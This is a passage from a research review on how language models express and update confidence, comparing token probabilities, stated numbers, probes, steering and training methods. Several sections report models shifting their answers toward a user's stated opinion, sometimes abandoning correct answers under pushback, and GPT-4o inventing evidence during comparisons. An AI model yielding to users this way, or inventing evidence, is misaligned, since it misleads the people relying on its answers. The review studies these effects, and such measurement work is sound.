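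Instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests, seems to cause much of this overconcentration. It raised the total probability of valid answers such as "red" and "blue", but it also made the models favor one of them too strongly. Newer models have not clearly improved. Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, found that GPT-5.2 always favored the more common color, while GPT-4.1 mini almost always favored the color mentioned first in the prompt.

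This behavior would badly distort an update measured from token probabilities. Suppose a model always puts 99.7% on the more numerous color. If the number of red marbles rises from 99 to 120, the chance of red rises from 50.3% to 55.0%, but the model's probability stays at 99.7%. If a blue marble instead replaces one of the 99 red ones, the chance of red falls by half a point, to 49.7%, but the model's probability drops from 99.7% to 0.3%.

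### How the question changes an update

Stated probabilities have a similar problem, because two ways of asking for them can produce different updates. *BASIL* compared three ways of asking while a user pressed an opinion on the model. The topics were how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behavior was socially acceptable. One method asked directly for a probability, another averaged five such replies, and the third asked how many times out of ten the model would say that the outcome was true. None of them used token probabilities.

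The table shows the average change in log-odds when the user added "I believe" followed by the outcome. Positive numbers are movements toward the user's opinion.

| Model | Direct probability | "Out of ten" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.161 | −0.802 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.551 | 1.159 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.641 | 0.000 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.294 | 0.413 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.398 | 0.894 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.152 | 0.283 |

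For a starting probability of 50%, the smallest Llama model's changes correspond to a rise to 76% with one question and a fall to 31% with the other. Mistral 7B appears strongly influenced by the user with the first question and not at all with the second. For the other four models, the "out of ten" question made the user's influence look larger. (For averages of five replies, the paper reports two different values for some models, including 0.171 and 0.301 for Mistral.)

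The "out of ten" scale allows only steps of ten percentage points, which may explain some of the difference. Answers of 0 and 10 also have no finite log-odds, so the averages depend on how the researchers treated those answers. For the questions about conversations, the prompts also presented the evidence differently. In the direct version, the user offered it as a reason for the opinion, while the "out of ten" version stated it as a known fact and then added the user's opinion. A model that treats the user's evidence as uncertain could reasonably respond differently to the two versions.

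The "out of ten" answers were also less consistent with Bayes' rule than direct probabilities were. Before anyone expressed an opinion, the typical gap between a model's posterior and the one implied by its other answers was above 0.4 for "out of ten" answers and about 0.3 for direct probabilities. Asking a model to forecast its own replies was therefore a poor substitute for asking it for a probability.

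### Two readings of the same coin tosses

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, come closest to comparing two readings of the same update. They gave open models information about a coin, either as a list of tosses or in another form, such as a total, and then took two readings from each model. The "continuation" is the token probability of heads as the next outcome in the sequence. The "estimate" is the model's answer when asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses. For the six models they ran on their own computers, they calculated the estimate by averaging the numbers from 0 to 100, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, so that rounding to a favorite number couldn't hide a difference.

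The readings often disagreed. According to the slopes that Li and colleagues measured, if Llama-3.1-8B read one list of 64 tosses with 25% heads and another with 75%, its continuation would differ by 37 percentage points between the lists, but its estimate by only one. When a source instead told the model the coin's probability of heads, the estimate responded but the continuation hardly did.

Some of this gap came from the choice of question. When the researchers asked for the probability that the next toss would be heads, the estimates of the three smallest models followed the list much better, with slopes of 0.43 to 0.66 instead of 0.02 to 0.32. A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, followed the list almost perfectly even with the first question.

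The researchers then added new tosses to see how firmly each model held its earlier view. They fitted the line

reading after the new tosses = c + a × (old share of heads) + S × (new share of heads)

and calculated the weight of the old evidence as

w = m × a/S

where m is the number of new tosses. For an ideal observer, w equals the number of old tosses. A record of 64 tosses should therefore count as much as 64 new ones.

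For Qwen3-8B, that record had a weight of only 3 to 7 tosses in the continuation, but 40 in the estimate, or 32 when the question was about the next toss. An observer who had seen 50% heads and then saw 16 tosses with 75% heads should move to about 55%. She would move to 69% if she gave the old record a weight of 5, and to 58% if she gave it a weight of 32. Both readings suggest that the model reacts too strongly to new tosses, but the size of the overreaction differs greatly between them.

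Three models also reasoned before answering. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 tosses then had a weight of 58 to 67, close to the correct value. So a model that reads a record poorly when it answers at once can update almost correctly if it writes out the arithmetic first.

### The missing comparison

The coin experiment compares two token-based readings in the models where both were available, so it can't show whether token-level probability changes when the written number stays the same. It also uses a simple problem with an exact answer, unlike most claims people ask about. For GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, Li and colleagues had only the models' replies.

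Other research often uses a different reading for each kind of model. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a study of Bayesian inference in an animal-guessing game, used the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for models that answer without reasoning, and stated probabilities for reasoning models. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from the reading as well as the reasoning.

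A direct test would use a leading current model, record both the written number and a token-level probability for the same claim before and after the same evidence, and repeat the calls to measure noise. None of the experiments above does this. One obstacle is that most recent reasoning models don't provide token probabilities. According to Kensho, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 provide them only with reasoning switched off, so a test on those models would leave out the reasoning that many users rely on.

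## Confidence inside the model and across a conversation

A model's written number and its token probabilities both come from its output layer, the last step in its calculation. If the model has a more precise confidence than the number it writes, that confidence should be present in the earlier steps. With an open model, researchers can look for it there and change it to see whether the written number changes too.

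A model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer the token has a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that later layers use. A linear probe predicts a quantity, such as the model's stated confidence, by multiplying each number in this list by a weight and adding up the results. Researchers choose weights that bring the sum close to that quantity on one set of questions, then test the probe on other questions.

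Researchers use activation steering to test whether information about confidence in a model's hidden states affects the confidence it states. They average the hidden states for answers the model gave with high confidence and subtract the average for answers it gave with low confidence. The difference is a direction in the space of hidden states. They then add a multiple of this direction to the hidden state while the model works on a new question, and check whether the model's stated confidence rises.

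Patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. A researcher might scramble the answer in the input and find that the model's stated confidence falls sharply. If copying a single hidden state from the original run into the scrambled one restores the confidence, that state carried information about the confidence.

### A signal just after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* used these tools to find out when a model computes its confidence. The prompt gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and then a request to choose a confidence class. A model processes text from left to right, so its computation at the line break can't depend on the request.

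| Where the researchers intervened | Effect on stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Last token before the answer | None detected |
| Line break just after the answer | Clear, strongest around layers 21 to 26 |
| The token after the line break | None detected |
| Colon where the model is about to state its confidence | Clear, mostly from layer 30 on |

Steering at the line break raised or lowered stated confidence. When the researchers scrambled the answer, confidence fell to the lowest class, and restoring the hidden state at the line break recovered part of it. They also replaced the line-break state of a high-confidence question with that of another question. The rating fell when the replacement came from a low-confidence question, but not when it came from another high-confidence one. The hidden state at the line break therefore contains information about confidence, not only about the content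 of the answer.

Next they cut the links that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In a short prompt asking for a digit from 0 to 9, cutting the link between the final colon and the line break changed about 21% of the ratings. Cutting the links between the colon and the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than cutting its link to an irrelevant token. So the model seems to form its confidence as it finishes the answer and retrieve it when asked. In a longer prompt, cutting the link to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens in between.

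The hidden state at the line break explained 38.0% of the variance in stated confidence. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10.0%, so at least 28 percentage points must come from something those measures miss. (Elsewhere the paper puts the hidden state's share at about 75%, so the exact figure is uncertain.)

None of this shows that the model has a more precise confidence than the rounded one it gives. The researchers trained the probe to predict the class that the model chose, and the probe could succeed even if the hidden state contained nothing more precise than the class. To test for a more precise confidence, they would have to compare answers in the same class and check whether those with higher probe readings are right more often.

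### Two measures and the decision to abstain

A model's hidden confidence would matter more if it affected the model's behavior. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 four-option factual questions. They recorded the token-level probability of the chosen option, adjusted it to match accuracy on other questions, and called the result calibrated confidence. In a separate call, the model rated its answer on a ten-step verbal scale. They then asked the same questions again and let the model decline to answer.

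GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and was about equally likely to answer or decline when its calibrated confidence was 77%. In all four models, calibrated and stated confidence together predicted which questions the model would decline better than either did alone. Stated confidence improved these predictions even though it was worse than calibrated confidence at predicting whether an answer was right.

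The researchers then tried to predict both measures from Gemma 3 27B's hidden state just before it answered.

| Measure | Variance the hidden state explained | Part that the other measure could not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Calibrated confidence | 0.58 | 0.45 |

They describe the two measures as "lossy readouts" of a richer internal representation, meaning that each keeps only some of the information in the hidden state. Calibrated confidence alone explains 0.39 − 0.27 = 0.12 of the variance in stated confidence, a correlation of about 0.35. If rounding and other random errors were the only losses, both measures would be noisy copies of one hidden quantity, and their correlation would be higher, at about √(0.39 × 0.58), or 0.48. On this rough calculation, the two measures draw on overlapping but different information.

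The probe left 61% of the variance in stated confidence unexplained, although "lossy" also suggests that everything in the measures comes from the hidden state. The richer representation predicted correctness no better than calibrated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.59 compared with 0.62.

Steering greatly changed how often Gemma abstained. It declined 28.2% of the questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. However, Kumaran and colleagues built the steering direction by comparing questions where Gemma strongly preferred answering over abstaining with questions where that preference was slight. The direction may therefore include a preference for answering as well as confidence.

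### What a probe cannot prove

A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. In the Gemma experiment with the line break, probes could also read confidence at the next token, where steering and patching had no effect.

The information may come from the wording of the question rather than from the model's work on it. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether ten sampled answers would agree. They compared each probe, at the first layer where it worked, with a simple classifier that used only the words of the question. In nine of eleven tests on factual questions, the probe did no better than the classifier. Some questions are worded in ways that show they are hard, and a probe can learn to recognize this.

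The geometry of probes is also easy to overinterpret. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one probe to predict how often a small model answered a question correctly and another to predict its stated confidence. Both worked, but their weights were nearly perpendicular, and their cosine similarity stayed below 0.04 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction). They conclude that the model has accurate information about its own reliability but fails to use it when stating its confidence.

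Two probes with perpendicular weights can still give correlated readings. Suppose one probe reads only the first number in the hidden state and another reads only the second. Their directions are perpendicular, but if those two numbers rise and fall together across questions, so do the readings. The angle between the confidence and accuracy directions also depends on the prompt. When Miao and Ungar compared average hidden states instead of probe weights, the similarity between the two directions reached 0.26 if the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 if the model solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply.

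### Confidence that builds while the answer stays the same

In reasoning models, researchers can observe confidence changing while the answer stays the same. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three open 32-billion-parameter models in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. In 84% to 89% of attempts, the model proposed only one answer, but proposed it about five to nine times before it stopped reasoning.

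After each proposal, the researchers inserted the unfinished sentence "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and averaged the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. They used these averages to find a direction for confidence in the model's hidden states. This direction also affected whether Olmo 3 kept checking its answer. Adding it at a proposal lowered the chance that the model would continue with a word such as "Wait" or "But" by 22 percentage points, and subtracting it raised that chance by 36 points.

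They also measured how far each hidden state already lay along this direction, without changing the state. In two of the models, this measurement had correlations of 0.49 and 0.64 with whether the model was about to stop, compared with 0.33 and 0.26 for the averaged digits. In attempts that ended in a wrong answer, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.58 for the hidden-state measurement and 0.09 and −0.03 for the digits.

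This comes closer to showing a hidden confidence that the report leaves out. The comparison is demanding because an average of digits is already finer than a single written digit. But in the third model, the hidden reading had no correlation with stopping. A model can also stop because it has spent a long time on a problem, and some attempts ended with a remark about this. Cheng and colleagues add that steering shows what effect a direction can have when researchers alter it, but not how much the model normally relies on it.

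### Four measures in one conversation

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tracked four measures of a model's confidence across the turns of a conversation. It is the closest test so far of whether stated confidence can stay the same while other measures change. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, and the user then sent one of four kinds of message. After each answer, Tran recorded the stated confidence, the average token probability of the answer (its likelihood) and P(True). The fourth measure came from a probe that Tran trained to predict correctness from the hidden states of the first answers and then left unchanged.

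The table shows the average change in each measure on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy was 59.5% before the second message.

| User's second message | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Frozen probe | P(True) | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.007 | 57.0% |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.002 | 56.5% |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.258 | 44.5% |
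| Objects and gives the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | −0.003 | 84.5% |

Asking again raised the likelihood and the probe reading, lowered stated confidence and left P(True) almost unchanged. When the user gave a wrong answer, P(True) changed the most. These averages combine increases and decreases. When the user gave the right answer, P(True) rose by 0.148 where the model corrected itself and fell by 0.411 where Tran's scoring recorded a change from right to wrong, often in error.

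In a pilot run in which the user asked again, the likelihood of the answer rose while stated confidence did not on 172 of the 200 questions. Stated confidence stayed the same on 121 of those and fell on 51. The likelihood probably rose because the answer was already in the conversation, and a model gives higher probability to text that it can repeat. Hidden updating would also raise likelihood while leaving stated confidence unchanged, but asking again gives the model no evidence about the answer.

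The probe didn't track whether the answer was correct either. On the 81 questions that the model got wrong both times, the probe's reading rose by 0.38 when the user only asked again. It rose by 0.64 on questions where the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it. Tran concludes that on this model the probe follows the answer the model keeps, whether right or wrong.

Part of the rise could come from testing the probe on the same questions it was trained on. A probe that has learned those questions perfectly gives wrong first answers a reading near zero, so almost any later change will raise the reading. Tran therefore repeated the analysis with questions the probe had not seen. The rise was still 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 for Llama-3-8B, but the pattern did not hold in four other models. Stated confidence fell after every kind of message only in Qwen2.5-7B, and in Phi-4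 it rose instead. The disagreement between measures is the more general finding. Most of the study is exploratory, and its advance prediction that stated confidence would rise when the user pushed a wrong answer failed.

The apparent quality of the model's confidence also depended on the measure used. After the user pushed a wrong answer, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.564 to 0.729, while the AUROC of likelihood fell from 0.852 to 0.630. P(True) stayed at about 0.86.

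### When the yardstick moves

Even a frozen probe that works on new questions may not measure the same thing throughout a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, then replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious. On questions about that topic, the probe's readings reversed, so that answers labeled false now looked more factual than answers labeled true. Its readings on general science questions stayed roughly the same.

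The conversation had involved a different model, so Gemma's own arguments did not cause the probe's movement. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that Gemma may be taking on the role set up by the conversation. The movement could then reflect what the model treats as the right thing to say in that role. Checking the probe on unrelated questions wouldn't have revealed the problem, because its readings on them barely changed.

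Stated confidence can also change for reasons other than evidence. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) compared useful hints with placebo hints that contained no information. Useful hints changed confidence significantly in 27 of 40 comparisons, and placebo hints did so in 18. Some measures, especially stated confidence, could rise just because the conversation had gone on longer, but a measure of whether the information so far was sufficient fell after a placebo hint. An experiment on updating therefore needs a baseline turn without evidence, to separate the effect of evidence from the effect of an extra turn.

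### Readiness to commit

Stated confidence may reflect a model's commitment to its answer more than the answer's chance of being correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and state their confidence. Later, each model saw its own answer and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format. For token-level confidence in models that don't reason before answering, the difference was 0.015, too small to distinguish from zero.

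Such a gap can arise even when stated confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to half its answers and 60% to the rest, is right at exactly those rates, and withholds every answer at 60%. Its confidence then has an AUROC of 1 for predicting which answers it withholds, but only 0.70 for predicting which are correct, because some answers at 60% are right and some at 90% are wrong.

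To deal with this problem, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token-level confidence could predict. In the models that don't reason first, what remained still predicted the later choice (median AUROC 0.64) but no longer predicted correctness (0.49).

Hidden states showed a similar split. A probe of Gemma 4 31B's hidden state just after it had answered, before it had read about any choice, predicted whether it would later stand by the answer with an AUROC of 0.94. Three reported measures of confidence together reached only about 0.82, so the hidden state contained information about the model's later behavior that its reported confidence did not fully capture. A probe for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66.

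These results count against the view that stated confidence is a noisy copy of the answer's token probability. A single belief that is often mistaken could still underlie both a model's stated confidence and its behavior. Someone who wrongly thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia will state high confidence and stand by her answer. Her confidence predicts her behavior better than it predicts whether she is right, because the same mistake affects both her confidence and her behavior. A model whose estimate of its own accuracy contains lasting errors would behave the same way.

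### One source or several

A model's expressed confidence can also change with the format of the question, which is a further difficulty for the idea that it has one hidden belief. Ghosh and colleagues asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five phrases, and as a decision to answer or pass. For the decision, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. The rank correlation was 0.126 between numbers and phrases, 0.247 between phrases and decisions, and −0.069 between numbers and decisions.

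Under these rules, a model should answer if it is more than two thirds sure. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. Heaping explains some of the weak correlations, since 13,121 of the 15,000 numbers (87%) were 90 or higher and left little variation, but it can't explain why a model that is really 90% sure would pass.

Tran argues that measures of confidence cannot all be estimates of one underlying confidence if they respond to different messages and disagree about the same turn. But imperfect measures of the same underlying confidence can still move in opposite directions. Suppose a model's hidden belief in an answer rises by 2 points, repetition adds 12 points to the answer's likelihood, and the length of the conversation takes 12 points off the model's stated confidence. The likelihood then rises by 14 points and the stated confidence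 falls by 10, even though both include the 2-point rise in belief.

Some evidence suggests that a model's different expressions of confidence share an internal source. The confidence direction that Cheng and colleagues found with a scale from 0 to 9 held up when they asked for a number from 1 to 100 or for "low", "medium" or "high". In Gemma 3, Kumaran found that the steering directions for stated and token-level confidence had a cosine similarity of about 0.80. In Gemma 4 the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.48, so the overlap differs even between two generations of the same model. Mazzaccara and colleagues found that the features behind verbal hedging in Qwen3-4B also affected its other expressions of uncertainty, although its written scores barely changed.

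Tran's own figures look less contradictory with asking again as the baseline. Asking again adds a turn but no evidence, so its effects can be subtracted from those of the other messages. Relative to this baseline, a user who pushes a wrong answer lowers all four measures: stated confidence by 0.07, likelihood by 0.12, the probe by 0.18 and P(True) by 0.265. A user who gives the right answer changes them by 0.05 or less, in mixed directions. The fall in all four measures is consistent with a common source, but the model sometimes switched answers after the user objected, and on those questions the second reading measured its confidence in a different answer.

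## Methods that recover finer reports: digits, repeated answers, distributions and training

Most users can't inspect a model's hidden states, but they can often get more from its output than one rounded number. The method that takes the least computation leaves the reply as it is and also uses the probabilities the model assigned to the other digits it could have written.

### Weighting the digits

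Merdjanovska and colleagues applied their digit-weighted average, which adds ten times the average tens digit to the average units digit, to the Qwen3-32B replies. The number of different values rose from 8 to 630 on the movie reviews, and from at most 12 to between 1,466 and 2,227 on the three larger tests.

The finer numbers allow cutoffs that the written ones don't. To reach 98% accuracy on the movie reviews, a company has to reject only 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. But rejecting some of the tied answers at random would do slightly better, at about 26%, so the improvement doesn't show that the digits contain new information.

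AUROC is a fairer test because it already gives half credit for ties, so breaking them at random wouldn't raise it. The scale became roughly 80 to 200 times finer, but the confidence was only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.661 to 0.670 on average over the four tests. Calibration barely changed, with average ECE going from 0.235 to 0.234.

The formula can also be badly wrong where the tens digit changes. Suppose a model is split evenly between "89" and "90", so its average is 89.5. The tens digit is equally likely to be 8 or 9, which contributes 85. If the software writes the 9, the units digit is certain to be 0 and the formula gives 85. If it writes the 8, the units digit is certain to be 9 and the formula gives 94.

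This error can make an update appear to go the wrong way. Merdjanovska and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the model always writes the most likely digit. Suppose the model gives "89" a probability of 51% and "90" a probability of 49%, and supporting evidence swaps the two probabilities. The model's probability-weighted average answer rises from 89.49 to 89.51, but the digit-weighted confidence falls from 93.9 to 85.1.

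A researcher with an open model can avoid the error by doing one short extra run per tens digit to get the missing probabilities for the units digit. Merdjanovska and colleagues consider their approximation reasonable because the tens digit matters most. That is a good defense for sorting reviews, but a weaker one for measuring an update of two or three points.

The number 100 needs its own rule because its first digit is a hundreds digit, which the formula treats as a tens digit. Suppose a model that writes digits separately is equally likely to write "95" or "100". The formula counts the "1" as 10, so the first digit contributes 50, the average of 90 and 10. If the model then writes "95", the second digit adds 5 and the total is 55, although the average of the two answers is 97.5. Qwen3-32B never wrote more than 98 on the movie reviews, but this problem would be frequent for a model that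 often writes 100.

### Weighting whole numbers

Models with a single token for each number up to 100 avoid both problems, because a researcher can average the whole numbers directly. In the example above, "89" and "90" would average to 89.5. Soru and Marshall used this method with GPT-4o in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025). They averaged all the probabilities the model might have written, weighting each by its token probability, and used the weighted standard deviation to measure uncertainty.

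On a test of only 72 events, their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.186, compared with 0.236 for plain GPT-4o. The improvement can't be credited to the averaging alone, because their system also received news and data on trends, and they corrected its probabilities using a separate set of past forecasts.

Either kind of weighting may recover little when a model reasons first, because the model may settle on a number before it writes the final digits. When Merdjanovska and colleagues let Qwen3-32B reason first, the AUROC of its label's token probability fell from 0.623 to 0.529, close to chance. The probabilities of confidence digits could become equally uninformative, but they report no results for digit weighting with reasoning.

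### Averaging repeated answers

Averaging a model's answers over repeated calls can recover a finer estimate without access to token probabilities. Suppose a model's belief is 92%, but it writes only multiples of five. If it writes 90 in 60% of calls and 95 in the other 40%, the average is 92.

The model would produce this mixture if its estimate varied uniformly from call to call by up to 2.5 points either way. The estimate would then lie between 89.5 and 94.5 and would exceed 92.5, the boundary for rounding up to 95, in 40% of calls. If the belief rose to 93%, the share of 95s would rise to 60% and the average answer to 93.

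Averaging fails if the mixture doesn't follow the belief. If the estimate varied by only a quarter of a point, it would never reach 92.5, and the model would write 90 every time, so a thousand calls would be no more informative than one. The mixture could also shift for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as a change in the wording of the prompt.

Detecting a small update can take many calls. A researcher might want a measured rise of 1.5 points in one claim's probability to be twice its standard error. With the mixture of 90s and 95s, that takes about 22 calls before the evidence and 22 after it. Jhang's repeat calls imply a standard deviation of 8.5 points for Qwen3-8B, which raises the number to about 257 calls before and 257 after.

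The next table compares the methods on Qwen3-32B without reasoning. The cost counts all tokens, relative to asking for a label without any confidence.

| Method | AUROC | ECE | Area under the stepwise curve | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One written number | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.713 | 1.7 |
| Digit weighting | 0.670 | 0.234 | 0.736 | 1.7 |
| Average of four replies | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.734 | 6.8 |

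Averaging four replies raised AUROC a little more than digit weighting did, but required four times as many replies. It also raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's AUROC from 0.691 to 0.705. With reasoning switched on, the gain for Qwen3-32B was larger, from 0.659 to 0.688. Each reply then contains new reasoning, so an average can reveal uncertainty that the digits of a single reply don't show.

Other models benefited less. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) prompted three small models three times per question, asked for several guesses with confidences, and averaged the confidences. Over five sets of questions, AUROC hardly changed for Llama-3.1-8B (0.592 to 0.593) or Qwen2.5-7B (0.616 to 0.613), but it rose for Ministral-8B (0.522 to 0.595). It also rose for GPT-4o (0.595 to 0.641). The prompt changed too, so these figures don't isolate the effect of averaging.

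Researchers who measure updates should average the probability of one fixed claim across calls. Suppose a model answers Yes with 90% confidence in one call and No with 60% confidence in another. Its average confidence is 75%, but its average probability of Yes is 65%, because the second answer implies a 40% probability of Yes.

### A probability for every possible answer

Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, told models to reason, list every plausible answer and divide a total probability of 1 among them. For open-ended questions, the list included "None of the above" to cover answers the model hadn't listed. The answer with the highest probability was taken as the model's answer, and that probability as its confidence. This differs from Jhang's five weighted estimates, which were guesses at the probability of a single claim.

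The table gives averages over three multiple-choice tests, two of them medical. The last column is the Brier score of a model that always states its average accuracy.

| Model | AUROC, one number | AUROC, distribution | Brier, one number | Brier, distribution | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.658 | 0.670 | 0.426 | 0.247 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.656 | 0.680 | 0.323 | 0.199 | 0.232 |
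| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.689 | 0.733 | 0.264 | 0.178 | 0.226 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.648 | 0.760 | 0.263 | 0.163 | 0.204 |

All four models were so overconfident that their single stated numbers scored worse than the constant. Distributions removed much of this overconfidence and better separated right answers from wrong ones, clearly for GPT-4.1 but only slightly for Qwen3-4B, whose Brier score was no better than the constant's.

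Without the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, GPT-4.1's ECE on the multiple-choice tests rose from 0.136 to 0.223. When Wang and colleagues themselves rescaled the unrestricted numbers, it fell to 0.109, but on open-ended questions the rescaling lowered the AUROC from 0.718 to 0.674. Removing "None of the above" also reduced performance on the open-ended questions, especially for Qwen3-4B, whose AUROC fell from 0.681 to 0.597.

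On competition mathematics, Qwen3-4B did worse when it reported a distribution instead of one number. Its AUROC fell from 0.741 to 0.653, and its accuracy fell from 73.4% to 67.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model working through a proof or calculation usually reaches one result and has no plausible alternatives to list. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, removed most of the disadvantage.

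Asking for a distribution doesn't help measure belief updating when a claim is simply true or false, because "true 90%, false 10%" gives the same information as "90%". It could help when several explanations compete. If the ground is wet, a model might move five percentage points from rain to a water-splashing festival, and the distribution would show that shift. But the model still writes each probability as a number, so it can round each one.

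### Asking which answer is more certain

Comparing two answers may be easier for a model than placing each on a scale. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, developed a method based on such comparisons, partly because GPT-4 had given a confidence of 0.9 for half of the questions in an earlier test.

The model first answers every question in a set. The researchers then pair each question with several others at random, show the model both questions and its answers, and ask which one it is more confident it got right. They treat the choices as results in a tournament and calculate a rating for each question. One of their three rating systems, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that

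P(question i beats question j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

and finds the scores s that best fit all the results. A question with a score of 3 should beat one with a score of 1 three times in four.

They tested five models on 14 sets of 250 questions and measured average accuracy as each model answered fewer and fewer of the questions. On this measure, the best rating system beat direct requests for a confidence by 6.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 405B, 3.2 for GPT-4o and 1.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Pairwise comparison also beat averaging over repeated replies in four of the five models, but did slightly worse for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already good at direct ratings.

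The method has other weaknesses. On two sets of commonsense questions, repeated replies worked better than the method for both Llama and GPT-4o. Asking GPT-4o to reason about each comparison lowered its result from 87.2% to 86.8%, because it sometimes invented evidence and became confident in both answers. The method also needs up to 15 comparisons per question. With Llama, its advantage over repeated replies grew from 2.2 points with five calls per question to 4.9 with 15.

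The ratings are also only relative. Shrivastava and colleagues rescale them so that the highest in each set becomes 1 and the lowest 0. If new evidence made a model more confident in every answer by the same amount, the comparisons and the ratings would stay the same.

Researchers could adapt the method to belief updates by asking a model to compare a claim with events of known probability. They might ask whether rain is more or less likely than drawing a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 90 of them red, then change the number of red balls until the model's answer switches. If the answers are consistent, seven questions are enough to find the switching point among 100 possibilities. The results may be unreliable, because models often handled such chances badly in the experiments with colored marbles.

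### Training with the Brier score

Li and colleagues' main method, ConfTuner, changes the model itself. The model answers a question and begins to write its confidence. The researchers record its probability qᵢ for each permitted number i from 0 to N, and then adjust its parameters to lower the loss

loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/N)²

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This is the average Brier score of all the numbers the model might have written. After a wrong answer, the model learns to give less probability to high numbers, and after a right answer, to low ones.

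The loss favors honest reports for the same reason that the ordinary Brier score does. If an answer has a probability η of being correct, writing a confidence of p adds an average penalty of (p − η)², which is smallest for the available number closest to η. The full loss is a weighted average of these penalties, so it is lowest when all the weight is on that number. With whole-number percentages, a model whose answer has a 66.7% chance of being right should give "67" a probability of 1.

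In theory, then, the model should stop rounding to multiples of five, but the incentive to do so is tiny. If the correct confidence is 92%, writing 90 instead raises the average loss by only 0.02², or 0.0004. It would take about 2,900 questions of exactly this difficulty for the average increase to reach twice its standard error, and ConfTuner trains on 2,000 questions of all difficulties. The model could still learn a smooth relationship by combining evidence from different questions, but the loss penalizes serious overconfidence much more than rounding.

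Perfect training would also remove the information that digit weighting tries to recover. Li and colleagues trained Llama on percentages, but trained Qwen and Ministral on a scale from 0 to 9, where 6 stands for 67%. On that scale, a perfectly trained model would write 6 with probability 1 for any belief between 61% and 72%. An update from 62% to 70% would change neither the written number nor the token probabilities.

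The method did improve calibration, as these averages over five sets of questions show.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

The training seems to have done more than make Llama write lower numbers. After Llama was trained on percentages, its choices among "high", "medium" and "low" also became more informative, and their AUROC rose from 0.572 to 0.651. But P(True), which needs no training, already had an AUROC of 0.669, almost as high as the 0.674 of the trained model's written numbers. Much of the information about correctness was therefore available before training, and ConfTuner may mainly have taught the model to express it in writing.

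Li and colleagues don't report how many different numbers the trained models wrote, so we can't tell from their results whether rounding decreased. Qwen and Ministral had only ten numbers to choose from. Llama's results suggest that a longer scale adds little. On the kind of question used in training, Llama's AUROC was 0.738 when it learned the 0–100 scale and 0.725 with the 0–9 scale.

### Whether rewards for honesty reduce rounding

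Reinforcement learning offers better evidence on this point, because researchers have examined the numbers that trained models write. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a method in which the model reasons, writes an answer and a confidence c, and receives

reward = y − (c − y)²

If a model states confidence c in an answer that has probability p of being correct, its average reward is p² − (c − p)². This is highest when c = p and p is as high as possible, so the reward doesn't favor bad answers just because their chance of being correct is easy to estimate.

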